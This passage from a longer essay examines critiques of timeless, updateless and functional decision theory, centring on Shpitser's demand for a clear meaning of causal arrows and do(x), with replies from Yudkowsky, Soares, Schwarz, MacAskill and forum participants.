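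So the charge of restatement holds for Newcomb's problem, where an intention node would be enough, but it fails for copies. The conclusion that cooperation can be rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was not new. By 2007 Spohn had proposed dependency equilibria, which allow it when the players' acts depend on each other. In TDT, the acts depend on each other because two machines are running the same program. TDT also answers the critic who said that nobody can decide in advance, because the computation is the one the agent carries out as she chooses, not an earlier commitment that she might abandon.

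The extra node doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, but Shpitser's own complaint was more basic. He wanted to know what the arrows meant.

### The dispute over do(x)

Shpitser's argument with Yudkowsky, in about 2012, began with a discussion of experiments. Shpitser had written that even a perfect Bayesian couldn't learn about cause and effect from Bayes's theorem alone. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought a Bayesian could do so if it also had a preference for simple causal structures and sufficiently detailed observations. On this view, a randomized experiment is a quicker special case of the same reasoning.

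Shpitser replied that simplicity selects a statistical model, and that someone must still assume its arrows are causal, since a chain and its reversal can fit the same data. He cited biologists who had inferred a protein signaling network from data and then tested it by changing the level of one protein with an RNA molecule. The protein downstream changed and the one upstream did not. He had no objection to assigning probabilities to causal models, so long as people were clear about what made a model causal. For him it was an assumption like this one:

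```
p(x | parents of x) = p(x | do(parents of x))
```

The parents of x are its direct causes. Probability theory has no symbol for the right side.

Yudkowsky was unwilling to define anything fundamental in terms of do(x). "There is no do() in physics," he wrote, and nobody observes the counterfactual worlds that do(x) seems to describe. Experimenters stay within the causal order too, since they intervene by connecting a random number generator to one of the arrows. He thought causal structure was real in the universe and do(x) was a convenient shorthand derived from it. A causal model, as he described it, lets someone who has thrown rocks only at trees predict what will happen when she throws one at a window. He also worried that Pearl might believe in free will, whereas he held that everything in reality has causes. Schwarz makes a similar point about robots.

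When Yudkowsky made clear that he was arguing against causality based on do(x), Shpitser replied that almost everything Yudkowsky had written about causal graphs, apart from exposition of standard material, was "now a complete mystery to me". He no longer knew what sort of graphs the TDT paper contained, or why they justified any conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He said that the same graph can depict many different models, so anyone who uses one has to explain which model they mean.

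Yudkowsky denied that Pearl's diagrams are defined through do(x). Shpitser replied that Pearl's book contains two kinds of causal model, and that one of them, causal Bayesian networks, is defined that way. The other kind, functional models, can be defined by a set of functions or by axioms about counterfactuals, such as whether a person with a headache would still have it if she had taken an aspirin an hour ago. Functional models make stronger assumptions than causal Bayesian networks, and someone who distrusts counterfactuals should like them less.

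Shpitser agreed that causality is a useful fiction, comparable to real numbers, and did not insist that do(x) was part of physics. He thought one might derive do(x) much as one derives addition. Addition represents regularities in handling objects, and do(x) represents regularities in what happens when algorithms with actuators act on the world. Another participant imagined a universe that runs on a simple grid of cells, where one could in principle answer every question by conditioning on the rules and the starting conditions. Shpitser accepted that there would be no do(x) at that level, because there would be no agents, but he saw it as useful at the coarser level where agents act on their surroundings.

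Other participants were also confused. One said that nobody seemed to understand Yudkowsky's ideas about causality well enough to build on them. They also asked why a decision theory should give causality a special place if, as Yudkowsky maintained, causal relations are just one kind of logical relation. Yudkowsky replied by asking why everything in the known universe is made of causality instead of logic in general. His reply gives a reason to expect causal structure in the world, but it doesn't explain how to combine causal and logical relations in one graph, which he himself listed as an open problem.

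### Whether a derived do(x) would be enough

Deriving do(x) would probably answer Shpitser's objection for the physical parts of a TDT graph. Pearl's functional models define surgery as a change to one mechanism among many, and Yudkowsky could adopt that definition without claiming that physics contains interventions.

An intervention on the node for a computation is harder to define. If two calculators are doing the same multiplication, an experimenter can force one to display a wrong number, but the other will still display the right one. No experiment changes the answer to the multiplication itself. An account of do(x) derived from physical causation therefore doesn't define what setting that node means, but TDT's results depend on setting it.

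A third participant had noticed that in TDT as Yudkowsky described it, computations cause other things but have no causes of their own. This person had once assumed that TDT connected computations to one another in a full graph, and that surgery cut a node in the middle loose from its parents. Surgery on a node without parents has no arrows to delete, so setting the node gives the same probabilities as observing it. In the TDT graph for Newcomb's problem, do(x) therefore gives the same results as conditioning on x. The agent gets $990,000 because Yudkowsky drew an arrow from her computation to the prediction, and she smokes in the lesion problem because he drew none from her computation to the lesion. Both choices are sensible, but Shpitser wanted a definition to determine where the arrows go.

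One commenter suggested that agents could learn such links from experience. If several copies of AIXI each controlled a robotic arm and saw all the arms move in unison, each copy would conclude that it controlled them all. That conclusion may be good enough for the arms, but it would be a poor general rule, since an agent who treated every reliable correlation as control would go wrong in the smoking lesion problem.

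Yudkowsky acknowledged much of this. The TDT paper postpones giving a formal algorithm, has no method for assigning prior probabilities to the outputs of computations, and describes its approach as "somewhat ad-hoc". An earlier forum summary lists cases in which Yudkowsky couldn't yet say how to generate the graph, including computations that are only uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. A predictor who is right 99% of the time may well be one of these cases. The paper represents fallible prediction with an arrow from the agent's computation, but someone still has to decide that the arrow belongs there and how strong it is.

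## Whether UDT and functional decision theory are defined well enough to use

Shpitser had similar trouble with UDT, and around 2014 he asked LessWrong members to explain it to him. He had heard someone call it "sane precomputed EDT" and wondered whether UDT worked at a level of description where causality disappears, as it seems to in the wave function of the whole universe.

A member known as cousin_it, who had recently written *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), answered by dividing the theory in two. In "simple UDT", the agent has every possible history of the decision problem and knows where she acts in each one. She then picks the best strategy, as in a one-player game. In "general UDT", she gets only a raw description of the world, such as a program that computes a universe, and must find herself in it. cousin_it thought that simple UDT completely solved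 the problems it applied to, but that general UDT had many unsolved problems. Shpitser replied that he was thinking about it.

### The absent-minded driver

cousin_it suggested starting with a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced. A driver will pass two exits that look the same, and at either one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. In the version in *absentminded driver*, a page on LessWrong, she gets nothing for leaving at the first exit, $4 for leaving at the second and $1 for driving past both. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her prospects are:

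```
expected payoff = (1 − p) × $0 + p(1 − p) × $4 + p² × $1 = 4p − 3p²
best p:           4 − 6p = 0, so p = 2/3
value:            $1.33
```

The puzzle begins when she reaches an exit and wonders which one it is. Under her plan she reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of her arrivals at an exit are at the first. If she uses that figure to choose a new probability of driving on at this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3. She then seems to have a reason to drop her plan as soon as she sees an exit.

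In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver's considerations on the road differ from those at the planning stage, but deny that this creates a paradox. They argue that the mistake is to treat a choice at one exit as a choice at both. If she assumes that she follows the plan at the other exit, she estimates on the road that continuing and leaving are each worth $1.60, so she has no reason to change the plan. Simple UDT avoids the issue because it doesn't use the probability that she is at a particular exit.

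Even here, someone has to decide what "strategy" means. Garrabrant pointed out under cousin_it's post that the word has two meanings in game theory. If the driver may toss a fresh coin at each exit, she can average $1.33. If she can toss a coin only once, before setting out, she will either leave at the first exit or drive past both, and can't average more than $1.

The same method covers counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is present or absent in each history before the agent acts, so smoking is $1,000 better in every history.

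Shpitser could have run this rule by hand, so it meets his demand for an algorithm. But it doesn't replace a causal theory. To use it in the HIV example, somebody would first have to specify how many patients would die under each treatment plan, which is what the g-formula calculates.

### Finding the agent inside a program

cousin_it thought that Shpitser's talk of EDT and wave functions made things too complicated, and offered a different motivation for UDT. Imagine a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Some automata can run in either direction, so there is no general notion of cause and effect for them. Yet one can build computers inside an automaton and let them control robot arms. Suppose a programmer knows the complete starting state, which may contain several computers of different designs all running the same program. What should the program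 do? cousin_it expected anyone who worked on this to give the program a description of itself, so that it could find its own copies. The program would then have to choose by the logical consequences of its possible outputs, since physical consequences wouldn't be available.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version that looks for those consequences by searching for proofs. Here agent() is the agent's program, and world() is a program that contains it and computes the payoff:

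```
for each payoff, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if arithmetic proves "if agent() = policy, then world() = payoff":
            return that policy
```

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the agent perfectly, the search begins with $1,001,000 and finds no proof that either policy leads to it. It then tries $1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing leads to it, and stops. Nobody has to specify where the simulation is, because any proof must take the simulation into account.

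This definition is precise, but nobody could run it in full, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists, and the search for one might never end. Shpitser had dismissed AIXI as uncomputable, and he could make the same objection here. Soares and Fallenstein reply that they are defining the best policy, not offering a practical method. Forum members had also found simplified versions in modal logic that a computer can solve. A precise definition still doesn't guarantee good results. In one game, two players each write down a number and receive that many dollars if the numbers add up to ten or less. A human who knows that the algorithm will predict her can write 9, and the algorithm responds with 1.

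### A program that always returns "Low"

A more serious difficulty appears when Soares and Fallenstein use the same search to evaluate a very simple agent:

```
agent():  return Low
world():  High pays 3, Med pays 2, Low pays 1
```

The best policy is High. But one can prove in arithmetic that agent() never returns Med, and in ordinary logic a false assumption implies anything. So "if agent() = Med, then world() = 3" and "if agent() = Med, then world() = 2" are both theorems. If the search reaches Med before High, it reports that Med is best.

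Ordinary do(x) avoids this problem. To set the output to Med, an analyst replaces the line that returns Low with one that returns Med. The edited model no longer implies that the output is Low, so there is no contradiction, and the payoff is 2. But suppose that another machine runs a program with different text that also always returns Low. Editing the first program doesn't change the second. The second program's output should change if it is supposed to be a prediction of the first's, but not if the two merely happen to agree, and the edit provides no way to tell which is the case.

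Proof-based UDT avoids the false-assumption problem when it evaluates itself. If arithmetic could prove that the algorithm would reject some policy, the search would also find a proof that this policy leads to the best payoff, and the algorithm would choose it. That would contradict the first proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. Soares and Fallenstein don't regard this as a full solution, because the method still gives wrong answers about other agents. They also considered replacing proofs with probabilities conditional on the program's output, which would allow for chance. But if a program is certain to return Low, the probability that it returns Med is zero, which brings back EDT's problem with zero-probability acts.

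### FDT's rule and what it takes as input

In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares put the rule for FDT beside the one for CDT. In simplified notation, with V for the value of the outcome:

```
CDT: choose the a that maximizes  E( V | do(act = a), x )
FDT: choose the a that maximizes  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph and x is what she has observed. A CDT agent sets her act and conditions on x. An FDT agent sets the output that her decision function gives for x, and doesn't condition on x. The name of the node for this output refers to the model that contains the node, but this circularity is harmless because programs can contain descriptions of themselves.

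The do in the second line is Pearl's operator, so on this point the charge that FDT restates existing machinery is correct, as Yudkowsky and Soares openly acknowledge. The new part is the graph, which must show how changing the output of one computation would affect everything else, including other computations. They had first considered an operator that would revise P to fit a false mathematical statement, but it wasn't clear how to define one. They therefore require the graph as an input, and call working out its structure from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

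They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about an unproved conjecture and its negation, one of which must be false. An FDT agent needs only a small part of this ability, enough to judge how a predictor would respond if her function had a different output. These are reasons to hope for a definition, but mathematicians usually don't know which of the two is false, whereas someone who has read the program above knows exactly what it returns.

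Shpitser doesn't appear to have commented on FDT, so applying his standards to it is a reconstruction. Like CDT, FDT would pass his three-part test for an algorithm once somebody had drawn the graph. He would probably then have asked what the arrows meant, as he did with TDT. In one forum answer, Shpitser recommended the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern to anyone who wanted axioms for something like responses to do(x). A typical axiom is that after X is set to x, X equals x. Pearl's surgery satisfies this because it removes whatever previously determined X. If X is a computation's output, the program's text and the rules of arithmetic still determine the old value, and FDT doesn't specify which of them to give up.

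### Schwarz and MacAskill on the missing definition

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is another form of the problem of the constant program. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption, so assuming that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz also complains that an agent who supposes her function has a different output would have beliefs that break the rules of probability. She would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

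Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different FDT output for one decision problem would also change its outputs for other problems. If so, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

Schwarz suggests supposing something that could have been true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is close to Spohn's proposal, and it avoids the contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which the agent imagines making her decisions with a different function. They reject it because she would also have to imagine every predictor of her real function responding as if that function had changed. She would still need to know which things in the world depend on it.

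The philosopher William MacAskill also makes this his main objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that a predictor need not simulate anyone. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor may beat chance just by asking people where they come from. FDT gives no way to decide whether such a prediction depends on the agent's decision function or is only correlated with it. Until it does, he says, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

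FDT needs facts about which function a machine computes, and MacAskill doubts that such facts exist. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function if it means "positive". MacAskill argues that the difference depends on how people read the display, not on the machines. An FDT agent might then have to one-box under one reading of the predictor's symbols and two-box under another.

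Schwarz asks what it means to change a function's output, even when everyone agrees where the function is, while MacAskill asks how anyone could find the function in the world. One forum reply to the calculator case was that the notation doesn't matter if knowing one machine's answer helps the agent work out the other's. That seems right for the calculators, but it is too broad as a general rule, because knowing whether someone smokes also helps one work out whether she has the lesion.

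Demski accepted much of this. He thought logical induction largely answered the worry about the rules of probability. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and it doesn't demand certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. But he said it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT. He wrote that the lack of a definition would look damning if any other theory could avoid the problem. He argued that CDT could not, because physics is mathematics and physical counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones. He withdrew that argument after another participant objected that a physical system can have well-defined causal counterfactuals.

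His other argument, that a causal graph may be no easier to learn, is stronger. A robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than to learn that they run on separate computers. A commenter on MacAskill's critique defended FDT more modestly. The commenter said that the missing definition matters to someone who wants to build FDT into a machine or state in principle which action is correct, but that the theory can still help people think about how they ought to reason. This is plausible for exact copies, where people agree about what depends on what, but the theory helps less with the Scots and the English, where people disagree about this.

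### The 2026 attempt to define a logical do-operator

In *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a LessWrong contributor tries to supply what is missing. The main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver can foresee whether a stranded agent will pay on arrival in town, and takes her there only if she will. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs 1. Once she is in town, refusing to pay appears to be worth 1,000 and paying 999.

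In ordinary surgery, it makes no difference whether the agent forgets what she has observed downstream of her act, because those events are in the future and she hasn't observed any. In a logical graph it does make a difference. "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", yet she already knows that she is in town. If she forgets this before setting the node, she compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing. There are four possible operators, and only the two that forget lead her to pay without an earlier commitment:

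| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut arrows into the decision | refuses | pays |
| Leave those arrows in place | refuses (this is EDT) | pays |

The contributor isn't sure whether the agent should cut the incoming arrows or leave them in place, though the final recipe cuts them. The choice matters when the agent has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, even though burning the money would not affect whether she dies. She burns the money if she leaves the arrows in place and keeps it if she cuts them.

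The operation is fairly clear once there is a graph. To get the graph, the agent starts with "an intuitive guess" about which logical facts cause which, then checks it against the patterns of independence in her beliefs. She can't make this check with facts she already knows, because certainty hides the patterns. The contributor suggests returning to an earlier state of knowledge, or treating two facts as related when their shortest proofs share structure. A commenter objected that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove, so shared structure might not capture cases where one fact makes the other less likely. The contributor acknowledges that a proper formalization would not need the guess.

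Shpitser would probably object to the check as well. Suppose the graph contains only "my algorithm one-boxes" and "the box is full". The two are related, and an arrow in either direction fits that relation. If the arrow runs from algorithm to box, an agent using the recommended operator one-boxes. If it runs from box to algorithm, the operator cuts the arrow and the agent two-boxes.

The contributor knows that independence doesn't fully determine a graph, but expects real graphs to contain enough other facts to settle which way the arrows point. Sometimes they would. If the predictor's errors affect the box and are unrelated to the agent's algorithm, an arrow from the box to the algorithm doesn't fit, because it would normally make the errors and the algorithm related. Researchers who infer physical causes from similar patterns can test the result by experiment, but nobody can do that with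 a computation. Shpitser would therefore have a defined operator, but not the independent account of the arrows that he had asked for.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, raises the problem of algorithms that are similar but not identical. Predictors rarely run an exact copy of the agent, so FDT needs a rule for whether a merely similar program's output would also have changed. If the rule is to ask what the agent would expect on learning her own algorithm's output, she would give up smoking in the lesion problem. Counting only effects on other algorithms doesn't help, because an algorithm could detect the lesion and then cause both the smoking and the disease. The 2026 operator handles this case if the arrow runs from the detector to the agent's decision, so the result depends heavily on getting the direction right.

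One reply was that Pearl's definitions are fairly circular too, since he explains causation through interventions and interventions through causation. This makes circularity a weaker objection to FDT, but an experimenter can carry out a physical intervention without first resolving the circularity in Pearl's definitions.

### Whether the work matters

In a comment from about 2022, Shpitser called this work neither interesting nor relevant to AI safety. He pointed instead to research that uses causal ideas to study algorithmic fairness and how well models perform under new conditions. He added that people who wanted to worry about the end of the world could worry about climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism. He didn't explain why he thought decision theory was irrelevant.

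MIRI worked on decision theory because CDT and EDT recommend strange and inconsistent behavior, which suggested to its researchers that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work. MIRI's Rob Bensinger has said that the purpose was never to make AI systems follow a particular decision theory, or to stop people from building CDT into them. MIRI would accept a machine that came to reason correctly without anyone planning it, provided the system was safe and people could still understand the parts that mattered for safety. Soares and Fallenstein likewise weren't looking for a practical algorithm. They thought anyone who can't state formally what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to design methods for approximating it. Given that aim, they didn't need to produce something Shpitser could run, but the lack of a definition is a problem by their own standard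 as well as his.
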